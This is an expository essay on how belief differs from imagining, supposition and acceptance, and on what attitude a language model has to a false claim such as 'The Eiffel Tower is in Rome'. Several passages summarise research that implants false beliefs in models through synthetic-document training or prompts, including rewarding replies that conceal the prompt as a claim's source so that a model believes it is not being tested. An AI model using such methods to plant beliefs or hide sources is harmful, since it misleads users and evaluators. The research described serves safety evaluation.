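# Belief, imagination and consistency in language models

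## Attitudes to a proposition, and how a language model comes to answer

A language model is a computer system that produces text, and most people meet one as a chatbot that answers questions, writes stories and works through problems. Much of that text consists of sentences that can be true or false. When a person says such a sentence, listeners judge from the circumstances whether she believes it, is making up a story, or is assuming it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call these ways of holding a claim attitudes. They disagree about whether a language model has any, and the words alone seldom settle the question, because a model can produce the same words in very different circumstances.

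Take the false sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". A model might produce it in four settings:

- A user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and the model gives the sentence as a plain statement of fact.
- A user asks for a story set in an altered Europe, and the narrator utters the sentence.
- A user writes "suppose the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and asks how far it would be from the Colosseum, and the model repeats the sentence as its starting point.
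- Developers train the model further on documents that assert the sentence, and afterwards the model gives it in reply to the plain question.

Researchers who try to change single facts inside a model already use this example. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) treats it as a new fact and describes how to rate the passages a model writes after the edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses the move from Paris to Rome as its running example.

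The plain question, the story and the supposition differ only in the text around the sentence, whereas further training changes the model itself. To train a model on a false claim, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. They had a language model turn this description into varied documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they put the claim in the original model's prompt, the text it receives before answering, using the most convincing of 20 versions. Both methods led the model to use the false claim in related tasks. When challenged, the prompted model often dropped the claim, while the trained model mostly kept to it.

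The training worked less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. The researchers trained one model on documents asserting that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. The location of the Eiffel Tower is also very basic knowledge, so training a model to place it in Rome might well have a similarly inconsistent effect.

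The wording of a reply sometimes hints at whether a model took a claim from its prompt or learned it in training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false claims in a marked slot of the prompt of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When the original model went along with such a claim, it almost always named the prompt as the source. A model trained on documents about one claim tended to assert that claim as its own knowledge. A different kind of training made this distinction less reliable. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about some ten thousand false claims, each document with its claim in the slot, and then gave it claims that the training had not covered. On simple questions, 86% of its replies followed the claim without mentioning the prompt, compared with 9% for the original model.

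### Content, format and attitude

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. Sentences in different languages can express the same proposition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates with "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss". The entry also gives the usual form for reporting an attitude, "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence that expresses the proposition. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else might doubt or fear it.

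Belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. People can believe something, such as that they have heads, without consciously thinking about it. To imagine a proposition is to entertain it as fictional or possible without taking it to be true. To suppose it is to adopt it as a temporary premise and work out what follows, such as how a candidate's election win would affect the economy. Philosophers disagree about whether supposing is a kind of imagining or a separate attitude.

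Words also express an attitude, which may not match the speaker's. A liar's statement, for example, expresses a belief that the liar lacks. For a language model, it is useful to talk about the stated attitude, which is the attitude the words express, regardless of what state, if any, lies behind them. The stated attitude of "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is belief when the sentence answers a plain question, but when a story's narrator says it, the sentence presents the claim as part of a fiction.

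The word "imagine" is ambiguous here because in everyday speech it often means having a picture in the mind. Myers, in *Imaginative Beliefs*, removes the ambiguity by dividing any mental state that represents something into content, format and attitude. Content is the condition under which the state is true or accurate. Format is how the state encodes that content. A photograph and a sentence can both record that a cat is on a mat, but they encode it differently. Attitude is the stance towards the content, which shows in what the state does, such as whether it guides action, and in what counts as success for it.

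These components vary independently. Two beliefs can share an attitude but differ in content. A belief that it is warm could take the form of a word-like symbol or of some quantity in the brain that rises with the temperature, and only the format would differ. A belief and a supposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can have the same content and format and differ only in attitude.

Philosophers separate attitude imagining, which is a stance toward a proposition, from imagistic imagining, which is thinking in images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) illustrates the difference with a fire at King's College. A woman who pictures a fictional fire there is imagining in both senses. If she pictures the fire after reading a news alert about a real one, she still has the image, but she believes that the fire is happening.

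The reverse case, attitude imagining without any image, is more controversial. Its defenders argue that readers of *The Lord of the Rings* imagine that elves can live forever, which no mental picture could show because it would take too long. Aristotle, Descartes and Hume all thought that imagination needs imagery, and some philosophers still do. People with aphantasia report that they cannot form mental images. If these reports are accurate, it is an open question whether they imagine in some other way or not at all. From here on, "imagining" means the attitude and requires no picture, so a lack of mental imagery would not by itself stop a language model from imagining.

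### From tokens to a reply

A model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a run of tokens, it computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, offer the example "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of a reply, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

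P(reply | conversation) = P(t₁ | conversation) × P(t₂ | conversation, t₁) × …

The software usually picks each token at random, favoring the more probable ones, so the same question can lead to different replies. For example, if after "The Eiffel Tower is in" a model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and "Rome" a probability of 0.001, about one run in a thousand would place the tower in Rome, even though the model had not changed. A single reply is therefore weak evidence of any settled state in the model.

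The probabilities come from a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. During pre-training, developers run the network on text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of each token that came next in the text. The usual penalty for each of these tokens is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to it. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

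This formula does not distinguish fact from fiction. It penalises a low probability for "Paris" in a guidebook as much as an equally low probability for "Rome" in a novel that has moved the Eiffel Tower there. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, illustrates this with three prompts. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", completes a sentence about Frodo Baggins returning home with "the Shire", and follows "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". A human reader checks Armstrong against the real world, Frodo against Tolkien's novels, and the nursery rhyme only for its wording, but the model produces all three continuations by the same process.

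A pre-trained model, which has had only this training, continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Shanahan describes one remedy, a hidden prefix that introduces a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent and includes a few sample questions with correct answers. The software adds the user's question after this prefix, which makes a helpful answer the likely continuation.

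Developers of today's chatbots change the weights again by fine-tuning the model. They first train it on example prompts with suitable responses. People then rate or rank its outputs, and the developers use these judgements to train a second system, a reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. They then adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Are Language Models Rational?* that raters can favour replies for being truthful, as well as for being helpful, concise or elegant. Hofweber and colleagues give weight to truthfulness because, on a widespread view, any false belief is defective.

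Fine-tuning can also use answers that a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known solution, or writes code that has to pass a set of tests, and the reward depends on the result instead of a rater's impression. Automatic grading can also reward false answers. In one experiment, Sutradhar and Roger used a language model as judge and rewarded replies that treated a false claim as true and never named the prompt as the claim's source.

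After training, the weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, while the text varies. Each new token depends on everything before it, including any instructions from the developer that the user does not see. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain the mechanism, called attention. For each token, the model computes and stores a key, which indexes a kind of information, and a value, which carries the information itself. At a later token, the model forms a query, matches it against the stored keys and draws in the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions. In this way, a "suppose" near the start of a conversation can raise the probability of "Rome" many sentences later.

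Shanahan holds that the differences between fact, fiction and rhyme are invisible at the level of what the model itself does, even after fine-tuning. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a model does nothing except predict tokens from the fact that developers pre-trained it to predict them, which they call the redescription fallacy. They argue that fine-tuning optimises the model for other functions, and that the objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does. None of them disputes the mechanics, but they disagree about what else might be true of a system that works this way.

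The word "model" can refer to the network itself, an instance of it or a character, and philosophers disagree about which of these, if any, could hold an attitude. Here, a model is the network with its particular weights, which can serve many conversations at once. An instance is that model together with the text of one conversation. A character is the person-like speaker that the output presents, such as a helpful assistant or a figure in a story. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, add that fine-tuning can give a model a default character, and they distinguish characters that arise in conversation from literary characters such as Frodo.

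### Which attitude, which norms, and whether evaluators need to know

Three questions arise about "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Which attitude, if any, does the model have to this proposition? Which norms, especially norms of consistency, apply to that attitude? And do evaluators, who test models for accuracy and safety, need to answer either question to do their work?

Hofweber and colleagues suggest asking first whether a model has the right kind of internal states, such as beliefs, then whether norms of rationality apply to those states, and only then whether the model meets those norms. The order matters because there are two ways of not being rational. A toaster is arational because norms of rationality don't apply to it, so it cannot break them. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that Paris is not in France is irrational, since the norms apply to her and she fails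 to meet them.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" to the plain question and, a few turns later, "Rome" to the same question. If norms of consistency apply to the model, it has broken one and is to that extent irrational. If they do not, the two answers are a product fault that a user may have good reason to complain about, but not a failure of rationality. The transcript is the same in both cases, so counting contradictions cannot show which description is right. And if "Rome" came from a story the user had requested in between, it may not contradict "Paris" at all.

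Raters can judge some properties of a text without taking a view about the state that produced it. *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, for example, treats a passage as inconsistent with itself if it places the Champ de Mars, the park beside the Eiffel Tower, in both Rome and Paris.

Other work uses the language of belief but defines it narrowly. Sutradhar and Roger say that a model "believes" a claim when it behaves as if it does. One application they have in mind is a safety test in which the model believes it is not being tested. They also examined the model's internal activity for signs that it registered the claim as false, because behaviour alone cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that has learned to go along with whatever the prompt contains.

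## How belief differs from imagining

Philosophers distinguish belief from imagining in two main ways. Functional accounts distinguish them by what each state does, including what causes it and which actions it leads to. Normative accounts distinguish them by what each state ought to achieve, and so by what is wrong with it if it fails. A state can function as a belief without achieving what a belief ought to. For example, a man might believe that he drives well because the thought flatters him. His belief fails a standard, since he ought to have looked at his record of accidents, but it is still a belief and still affects how he drives.

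### Truth as the standard of correctness

Someone who believes that snow is black is mistaken, but someone who only imagines it is not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* uses this example to explain the slogan that belief aims at truth. The slogan comes from Bernard Williams, whose 1973 essay *Deciding to believe* deals with factual beliefs, such as that it is raining, and not with religious or moral convictions. Williams meant three things by it: that people assess beliefs as true or false, that to believe something is to believe that it is true, and that saying "I believe that it is raining" is normally a qualified way of claiming that it is raining.

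Later philosophers, including Peter Railton and David Velleman, took the slogan to name a single feature that every belief must have and no other attitude has. It has to be more than representing something as true, because people also do that when they hope or imagine.

Taken literally, the claim that belief aims at truth means that the believer, or some unconscious system in her mind, pursues truth as a goal. David Owens objected in 2003 that this makes believing too much like guessing. A quiz contestant aims to guess correctly, but she can weigh that aim against others and decide when to stop thinking and guess, whereas a believer can do neither. A large reward for believing that today is not sunny would give someone a reason to try to believe it, but would carry no weight when she considered whether the sun was out. Some philosophers reply that belief's aim does compete with other aims.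 Others point out that a guess is an act and a belief is a state, which may be why we can choose only the guess.

Many philosophers prefer to read the slogan as a rule: a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, argue for this rule from the way people make up their minds. When a president asserts that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction, a listener can decide whether to believe him only by considering whether Iraq has the weapons. The facts do not settle in the same way whether to imagine or suppose that it has them.

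Shah and Velleman argue that responsiveness to evidence alone cannot explain why people consider only truth when they deliberate about whether to believe something. If a belief needs to respond only loosely to evidence, wishful beliefs are possible, but the exclusive focus on truth is unexplained. If it must respond strictly, wishful beliefs are impossible, and plainly there are some. They conclude that the concept of belief includes truth as the standard of correctness, as well as some responsiveness to evidence. Anyone who asks whether to believe something applies this standard, but wishful thinking can still influence beliefs when nobody asks. Velleman had earlier tried to derive the standard from belief's aim, but he gave this up because how a state ought to turn out does not follow from the process that controls it.

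Sinhababu (2013), in *Distinguishing Belief and Imagination*, argues against the idea that applying a norm of truth to a state makes it a belief. In one case, a man resolves to imagine that a woman loves him only if she really does. He then gets carried away and imagines it anyway, knowing that she does not. He has broken his own rule, but he has not come to believe that she loves him. In another case, Priscilla, a convinced pragmatist, thinks that only usefulness matters in how she represents the world. She rejects the norm of truth, yet she obviously still has beliefs.

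These cases show that a believer need not accept the standard, not that beliefs are exempt from it, and Sinhababu himself agrees that truth is the norm of belief. A more serious difficulty is that a wrong guess also fails by this standard, so the standard separates belief from imagining but not from every other attitude. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, goes further and denies that any special kind of norm applies to belief. In his view, valid prescriptions about what to believe always rest on more general values, such as moral or personal ones. If he is right, belief must differ from other attitudes in what it does.

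### Evidence and control

Beliefs tend to change with the evidence. A woman who believes her keys are in the car will usually stop believing it once she has searched the car without finding them. Imagining is less constrained by evidence. Sinhababu observes that when he reads *Macbeth*, he sees words on a page and vividly imagines three witches, although he does not believe witches ever existed.

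The claim that beliefs respond to evidence is descriptive, but it has a normative counterpart, which is that people ought to respond to evidence even when they fail to. Wishful thinking is one exception to the descriptive claim, and fiction may provide another. In *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti draw on psychological research into how people form beliefs from fiction, and argue that some of these beliefs are a problem for the view that belief by its nature aims at truth.

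There are also exceptions among imaginings. People picture an old couch in a new apartment to find out whether it will fit, which works only if they picture both at the right size. Myers describes a woman, Madelyn, who imagines pouring leftover soup into a container and concludes that it will fit. If she had seen more soup in the pot, she would have imagined more. Her imagining also supports further inferences and guides her hand to the container. For these reasons Myers counts it as a belief in the form of an image. One could instead say that the image only leads her to a separate belief, though Myers argues against this. On either view, the case challenges the distinction between belief and imagining less than it first seems to, because imagery is the format of her thought and doesn't settle whether her attitude is belief or imagining.

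Belief and imagining also differ in whether we can do them at will. Anyone can decide to imagine that the floor is lava, but no one can simply decide to believe it. According to *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception*, Hume thought this was a contingent fact about people, much like their inability to control hiccups. Williams thought that the concept of belief rules out believing at will. If a person could believe something at will, she could do so whether or not it was true, and she would know this, so she could hardly regard the result as her view of how things are.

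Shah and Velleman explain more exactly why a person cannot make a judgement at will. She can affirm a claim in her mind whenever she likes, for example by telling herself a story, and the story may stay with her as a fantasy. But an affirmation is a judgement only if she makes it in order to get the truth right, and she cannot do that while affirming something arbitrarily.

People have indirect control over some beliefs. If someone offers a man money to believe that his kitchen is clean, he can clean it and then believe it. Imaginings often arrive without any decision, as daydreams do, and some are hard to stop. So an attitude that a person adopts just by deciding to is probably not belief, but a thought that simply came to her could be either belief or imagining.

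### Action, inference and emotion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from a children's rhyme to compare a liar who believes his pants are on fire with one who only imagines it. The first will probably pour water on himself, and the second probably won't. Pretend play is the hardest case for telling belief from imagining by what people do, because a child who imagines that she is a cat crawls about and meows. Velleman took such behaviour to show that imagining can motivate action much as belief does, and Shah and Velleman add that assuming and supposing also dispose people to act as if something were true.

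One reply, which O'Brien (2005) argues for in *Imagination and the Motivational View of Belief*, is that "acting as if" does not pick out a single motivational role. The child pretending to be a cat may meow at her dinner, but she will not try to jump onto the roof. Sinhababu replies that beliefs do all the motivating, including in make-believe. The child wants to play at being a cat and believes that meowing is a way to do it. Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, accepts that imaginings guide action but holds that beliefs determine whether and when they do. This fits the way a game ends. When the child notices a car coming, she acts on her belief about the car instead of on what she was imagining.

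*Aiming at Truth* raises the possibility of distinguishing belief by how it forms as well as by its effect on action, since assuming and imagining are not sensitive to evidence in the way that belief is. Together, these two conditions exclude the child's game from counting as belief, but not Madelyn's soup.

Another difference is that beliefs can serve as premises in reasoning on almost any subject, whereas imaginings mostly stay inside a game or story. Tamar Szabó Gendler calls this containment "quarantining". For example, a person who imagines winning the lottery does not expect to find a million dollars in her bank account.

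Within a game of pretend, though, imaginings combine much as beliefs do. The psychologist Alan Leslie invited children to a pretend tea party with empty cups. When someone tipped one over, the children went on to imagine that cup as empty and the others as full, but they did not expect the real table to be wet. Sinhababu gives an example that mixes belief with imagining. He believes that fire would endanger him and imagines that his house is on fire, but also imagines that he is an indestructible superhero. He does not come to believe or imagine that he is in danger. A person can also believe something while imagining the opposite without any conflict.

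Imagination and belief are not completely separate. A child who has imagined a monster in the closet may hesitate to open the door, an effect that Gendler calls contagion. Beliefs also affect what people imagine. The children at the tea party used what they saw and what they knew about liquids to work out which cup was empty. Myers allows that a belief, too, may be partly cut off from a person's other reasoning, though not completely. How far a belief or an imagined idea affects other thinking is therefore a matter of degree. This describes how minds work, and whether beliefs ought to be consistent is a separate question.

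Emotion is the weakest of the usual marks. If the liar believes that his pants are on fire, he is afraid. On Kendall Walton's view, someone who only imagines a fire does not feel genuine fear. But people weep over Juliet and cover their eyes during horror films. Some philosophers conclude that imagining can cause real emotion. Others think these feelings are imaginative counterparts of emotions, just as imagining is a counterpart of belief. The disagreement is largely about what an emotion is, so it is of little help in deciding whether someone believes or imagines something. This mark, too, concerns what the state does, not what anyone ought to feel.

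These functional marks are tendencies. Some states, such as an actor's deep immersion in a role, may have some marks of belief and some of imagining.

### Supposition and acceptance

A mathematician may suppose there is a largest prime number in order to derive a contradiction. She does not believe it, and it is not a mistake for her to suppose something false. Shah and Velleman say that people keep an assumption only as long as it serves an inquiry or argument.

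Sinhababu thinks that supposing is imagining for a particular purpose. A chess player may expect a careless opponent to blunder and still suppose that the opponent will find the best move. Sinhababu suggests that she does this by imagining the move and developing the scene from there. An outright contradiction is difficult to imagine, so he proposes that a person supposing one usually just imagines that the contradictory sentence is true, without working out what the situation would be like.

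Philosophers who separate imagining from supposing usually say that imagining involves richer detail and stronger feelings. Gendler adds that people resist imagining that killing infant girls is right, but have no such trouble supposing it for the sake of argument. None of these differences is generally accepted. An imagined story can be sparse and dull, and a supposition about one's own death can be frightening. Margherita Arcangeli treats supposition as a distinct type of imagination.

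Acceptance is closer to belief in how it affects action. A defence lawyer may think her client is probably guilty and still accept his innocence for the trial. She uses it as a premise when deciding which witnesses to call and how to question them. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) describes acceptance as a policy of taking a proposition as a premise, whether or not one feels it to be true. For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that a proposition is true, and a person cannot decide to have that disposition.

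In *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context*, Michael Bratman (1992) emphasises that acceptance depends on context. Someone planning building work may take it for granted that every cost will be at the top of the estimate, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. She would not assume this if she were betting on the final bill, even though her beliefs about the costs would be the same. Similarly, a lawyer can accept her client's innocence in court and decline to lend him money that evening.

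Practical reasons can therefore justify acceptance in a way they cannot justify belief. Acceptance also differs from the mathematician's supposition, because the lawyer acts on her premise for weeks. It need not involve imagining either, since she may never picture or elaborate a world in which her client is innocent. Shah and Velleman use "acceptance" more broadly, for any attitude of regarding something as true, including belief, imagining and the lawyer's attitude.

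### Whether imagining reduces to other attitudes

This section has so far treated imagining as an attitude in its own right. Peter Langland-Hassan denied this in 2020. In his view, to imagine something is to think in a rich way about what is possible, fantastical or pretended without committing oneself to its truth, and people do this using ordinary judgements, beliefs, desires and decisions. He still accepts that people imagine things, just as people do regret things even though regret may be a combination of other attitudes.

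Chasid (2025), in *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining*, sets out Langland-Hassan's proposal with an example before criticising it. Mary is reading a novel in which Bernie Sanders is president of the United States, and she imagines that he is president. According to Langland-Hassan, she is judging that Sanders is president *in the novel*. In other circumstances, the same imagining might be a desire that he become president, or a judgement that he could.

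The content of the underlying attitude therefore need not match what the person imagines. This lets Langland-Hassan account for many of the marks without a second attitude. A child who imagines that a lump of mud is a pie does not eat it. On his account, this is because she believes only that it is a pie in the game. That belief is true, responds to evidence and guides what she does. If he is right, the child and someone who takes the mud for a real pie differ in which proposition they believe.

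Chasid's first objection concerns spontaneous imaginings. A person may find herself imagining that two dice are chatting, or that a week in Fiji lasts five days. No novel or game supplies the missing words here, so the most likely candidate is a judgement that such a thing is possible though not actual. Chasid argues that this does not fit, because the imaginer has no evidence for anything, feels no conflict with her other beliefs and cannot report having made a judgement. If asked, she may well say that dice cannot chat. In experiments that Chasid cites, children judged flying pigs impossible, yet a child can easily imagine one.

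The objection also draws on emotion. A daydream in which gazing at three new moons prevents cancer can make a person cheerful, but judging that this is barely possible would not cheer anyone. Desires are no better a substitute for imagining, since few people want a week in Fiji to be shorter.

One step in this argument is weaker than the rest. Langland-Hassan suggests that a daydream about driving a Mustang might be a judgement that driving one would ease a midlife crisis. Chasid answers that people make such judgements deliberately, whereas daydreams are spontaneous. But judgements can also be spontaneous, as when someone hears a siren and thinks that an ambulance is near. The difficulty about outlandish imaginings does not depend on this step.

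Chasid's second objection is about rewatching films. In David Fincher's *The Game*, a man appears to have shot his brother dead by mistake and to be about to kill himself. The film later reveals that the brother is alive and the man was never about to die. A viewer who has seen the film before knows this, but can still imagine the brother's death and feel dismay. She cannot be judging that the brother is dead in the film, because she knows he is alive.

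A defender of the reduction could say that the viewer judges only what the film *presents* as true at that moment. Chasid replies that dismay would then require a matching desire, presumably that the film not present the death at this point. Cutting the scene would satisfy that desire, but the viewer's relief comes from the later revelation. Langland-Hassan also appeals to norms of engaging with fiction, under which people should feel what similar real events would make them feel. Such norms seem hard to apply to a daydream.

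Anyone who defends the reduction must name a plausible judgement, desire or decision behind even the most pointless daydream, and must explain why the daydream produces the feelings it does. Repeated dismay at a familiar film seems harder to explain than a daydream. Those who treat imagining as a separate attitude must explain why a state that resembles belief in inference and emotion has so much less effect on action, and giving that state its own name does not explain this. They also need one more attitude in their theory. Chasid thinks that simplicity alone cannot justify a theory as counterintuitive as the reduction, but he grants that Langland-Hassan may be right about some cases, including pretending and conditional reasoning.

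### The marks side by side

The table treats imagining as a separate attitude. Its first row gives a standard the attitude should meet, and the other rows describe what usually happens.

| Mark | Belief | Imagining | Supposition | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only if true | Yes | No | No | No; it should suit the purpose |
| Responds to evidence | Usually | Only when accuracy is the point | Not as a condition of adopting it | Partly; practical reasons count too |
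| Open to direct choice | No | Often, but some imaginings come unbidden | Yes | Yes |
| Guides action | Yes, together with desires | In pretence, perhaps only through beliefs | Mostly guides reasoning | Yes, within its context |
| Spreads into other thinking | Widely | Little beyond the game or story | Little beyond the argument | Little beyond its context |
| Stirs emotion | Often | Often | Seldom | Not typically |

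## States between belief and imagining

Some states have only part of the usual profile of belief. Philosophers call such states intermediate, but they use the word for three separate claims:

- There is a further kind of attitude, distinct from both belief and imagining, that has some marks of each. This is an intermediate attitude.
- A single state can be both a belief and an imagining. This is possible only if "imagining" means thinking in images, since one state cannot both take a proposition to be true and merely entertain it.
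- A person can be a borderline case of believing something because she has only some of the dispositions that make up the belief. This is in-between believing.

The claim that there are borderline believers and the claim that there is an attitude between belief and imagining are independent of one another. Some men are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, but this does not require a third kind of height. Similarly, there could be borderline believers even if no such attitude existed.

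Each claim also has a simpler rival, which is that the person has two ordinary states that conflict or alternate. For example, she may believe one thing and imagine another, or switch between two opposed beliefs.

### Why a middling credence is something else

A woman about to toss a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. She would pay up to 50 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it does, and she would say that she has no idea how it will land. Her bets and her words both fit that credence, so her state of mind is easy to describe. She is uncertain whether the coin will land heads, but she is not in a state halfway between believing and imagining that it will.

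People with delusions, by contrast, assert very strange things with conviction, which a credence of 0.5 would not explain. Thinking in images is also separate from strength of belief. Madelyn, who pictures her leftover soup fitting into a container, could be almost certain it will fit or think it only fairly likely. Myers allows that imaginings might amount to degrees of belief as well as outright belief.

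In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet her Black students never look bright to her, and she is more surprised when one of them makes a good point than when a white or Asian student does. A credence of 0.5 would describe her badly, because someone with that credence would hesitate when arguing for equality, and she does not. Schwitzgebel argues that the dispositions that make up a belief vary along many dimensions, so a single number often cannot summarise them.

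### A further attitude: delusion and religious credence

People with Capgras delusion sincerely assert that an impostor has replaced their spouse or another relative. In one well-known case, the patient went on eating, sleeping and living with the supposed impostor. Anyone who plainly believed this would surely call the police or look for the missing person. But the patient is not pretending either, and he maintains his claim when given evidence against it.

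*How to Distinguish Belief from Imagination* (2019) explains Andy Egan's proposal that some delusions have a functional role between the typical roles of belief and imagining. Egan calls this state "bimagination". He reasons that the marks of belief usually occur together but do not have to. A state could lead someone to assert a claim in earnest while having little effect on his plans or his other beliefs.

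Gregory Currie explains delusion using two ordinary states. The patient imagines that his wife is an impostor, and he falsely believes that he believes it. This explains why he talks like a believer but often fails to act like one. *Imagination and delusion* objects that beliefs about one's own beliefs seem to be self-fulfilling. Someone who thinks he believes a claim will normally start to reason from it, so Currie needs to explain why the imagining does not turn into a belief. Self-deception may be an exception, and perhaps delusion is another.

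A still simpler view is that delusions are ordinary beliefs and that something stops them from having their usual effects. Some defenders of this view start from the theory that people automatically believe whatever they entertain and need mental effort to reject it afterwards. Noordhof's *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism* describes an experiment they cite. Participants chose prison sentences after reading statements about offenders, with true statements in black and false ones in red. Some also had to watch a stream of numbers for the digit 5. These distracted participants gave sentences of 11 years when the false statements made the offender look worse and 5 years when they made him look better. The others gave 7 and 6 years. On this theory, a strange experience distracts people with delusions in the same way, so they never reject the idea it suggests.

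Noordhof thinks the participants may simply have trusted what they read, as people usually do, and lost track of which statements were false. He also points out that a Capgras patient has the strange experience only when he sees the relative, so he is not under this kind of strain for much of the day or when talking to a psychiatrist. This also counts against the idea that the patient believes the claim when he sees the relative and drops it when the relative leaves. If he still affirms it to the psychiatrist in the relative's absence, his attitude does not simply follow the experience.

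Philosophers also dispute whether people with delusions have the capacity to respond rationally to evidence. Carolina Flores argues that belief requires only this capacity, which strange experiences, motives or biases can block. She notes that some patients avoid evidence against their delusion, as if they knew what it would show, and that many give the delusion up during cognitive behavioural therapy. Noordhof replies that doing something once does not prove a capacity, since a poor darts player may hit the bullseye by luck. Therapy might give patients the capacity rather than unblock one they already had.

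Behaviour could help to separate these readings. If a delusion is an ordinary belief and an obstacle, such as a fear of hospital, stops the patient from acting on it, then removing the obstacle should lead the patient to act. If it is a distinct attitude, the patient should remain convinced but inactive even when there is no obstacle. The answer may differ between delusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people who think that enemies are following them leave their jobs and move to another city, while other delusions have little effect on behaviour. The people who move seem to have ordinary beliefs, so Egan's proposal is more plausible for the delusions that have little effect on behaviour.

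Noordhof objects that proposals of this kind fit the patient well but explain little, because they leave unclear what else we should expect someone in the hybrid state to do. This seems a fair criticism of "bimagination" as long as the term only records the mixture that patients already show.

Neil Van Leeuwen gave a more detailed account of a different attitude, religious credence, in the journal *Cognition* in 2014. "Credence" here means a kind of attitude, not a number from 0 to 1. He contrasts it with factual belief, which in his account has three features. Factual beliefs guide people in every practical setting, even during make-believe. They supply the background for other attitudes, as the children's knowledge of liquids did at the pretend tea party. And they tend to change in response to contrary evidence, whether or not the person wants them to.

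Religious credence guides people mainly in settings such as worship, does not provide general background for other thinking, and resists evidence. In these three respects it is closer to imagining than to factual belief. It differs from ordinary make-believe in that people treat acting on it as good or required, and defer to special authorities, such as a priest or a prophet, about its content. These specific features make the account easier to test than the bare claim that a state mixes features of belief and imagining.

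Myers notes that others, including Neil Levy, regard religious convictions as beliefs. A defender of that view could say that the content of a doctrine, rather than people's attitude to it, explains much of their behaviour. Suppose a woman says in church that God protects her family, and locks the front door at night. She may believe both that God protects people and that burglars are a danger, and these beliefs don't conflict if she thinks God expects people to take care. Or she might really believe in divine protection on Sundays and doubt it on other days.

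A better test would use a doctrine that clearly calls for different conduct outside worship. If a sincere believer ignored the doctrine outside worship but never doubted it when asked, this would favour Van Leeuwen's view. If her confidence in it changed with the setting, this would look more like alternating belief.

Susanna Schellenberg uses imaginative immersion to argue for a continuum between imagining and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that an actor absorbed in a role partly loses awareness that she is only imagining, and so comes closer to taking the fiction to be true. Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett reply that merging two attitudes because of borderline cases is unlikely to help psychology. The actor may still believe that she is on a stage but be paying less attention to that belief. A real fire alarm in the middle of a scene would help test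 this, because an actor who still has the belief should be able to react at once.

### Beliefs in the form of images

Myers does not propose a new attitude. The beliefs in the form of images that he defends are "realistic" imaginings, which people undertake in order to get something right, such as picturing the inside of the fridge to work out what is there. Myers gives two arguments that they are beliefs. The functional argument goes as follows:

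1. Beliefs respond to evidence, are available for many different inferences, and guide action.
2. Realistic imaginings do all of these things.
3. The best explanation is that realistic imaginings are beliefs.

Myers supports the second premise by pointing to how much Madelyn can do with one picture. She can conclude that the soup will fill less than three quarters of the container, that it will probably splatter, or that it is darker than the container. The picture may also guide how she pours and when she stops. A daydream about soup or a pretence would not support these conclusions or guide her actions in the same way.

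One objection is that people can imagine at will but cannot believe at will. Myers replies that Madelyn can picture the soup overflowing whenever she likes, but cannot choose whether that picture is a belief, because she cannot choose to make it respond to her evidence and guide what she does.

The epistemic argument concerns what imaginings can justify:

1. Realistic imaginings can justify beliefs directly, without a further inference.
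2. A state can directly justify believing its content only if it represents that content as true.
3. So some imaginings represent their content as true.
4. Perceptions and memories also do this, but a realistic imagining is like a belief in a further way: it justifies other beliefs only if it has a basis in good evidence itself.
5. The best explanation is that it is a belief.

The fourth step matters most. If Madelyn pictures the soup fitting because she is hopelessly optimistic, her picture gives her no good reason to think it will fit, and others could criticise her for imagining it that way. Someone who rejects the argument might instead question the first premise, saying that the picture justifies a belief only together with her background beliefs about soup and containers.

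The argument may seem circular, since it uses Madelyn's belief that the soup will fit to justify her belief that the soup will fit. Myers answers that the two beliefs differ in content. The picture represents a detailed scene changing over time, while the belief she would put into words is only that the soup will fit.

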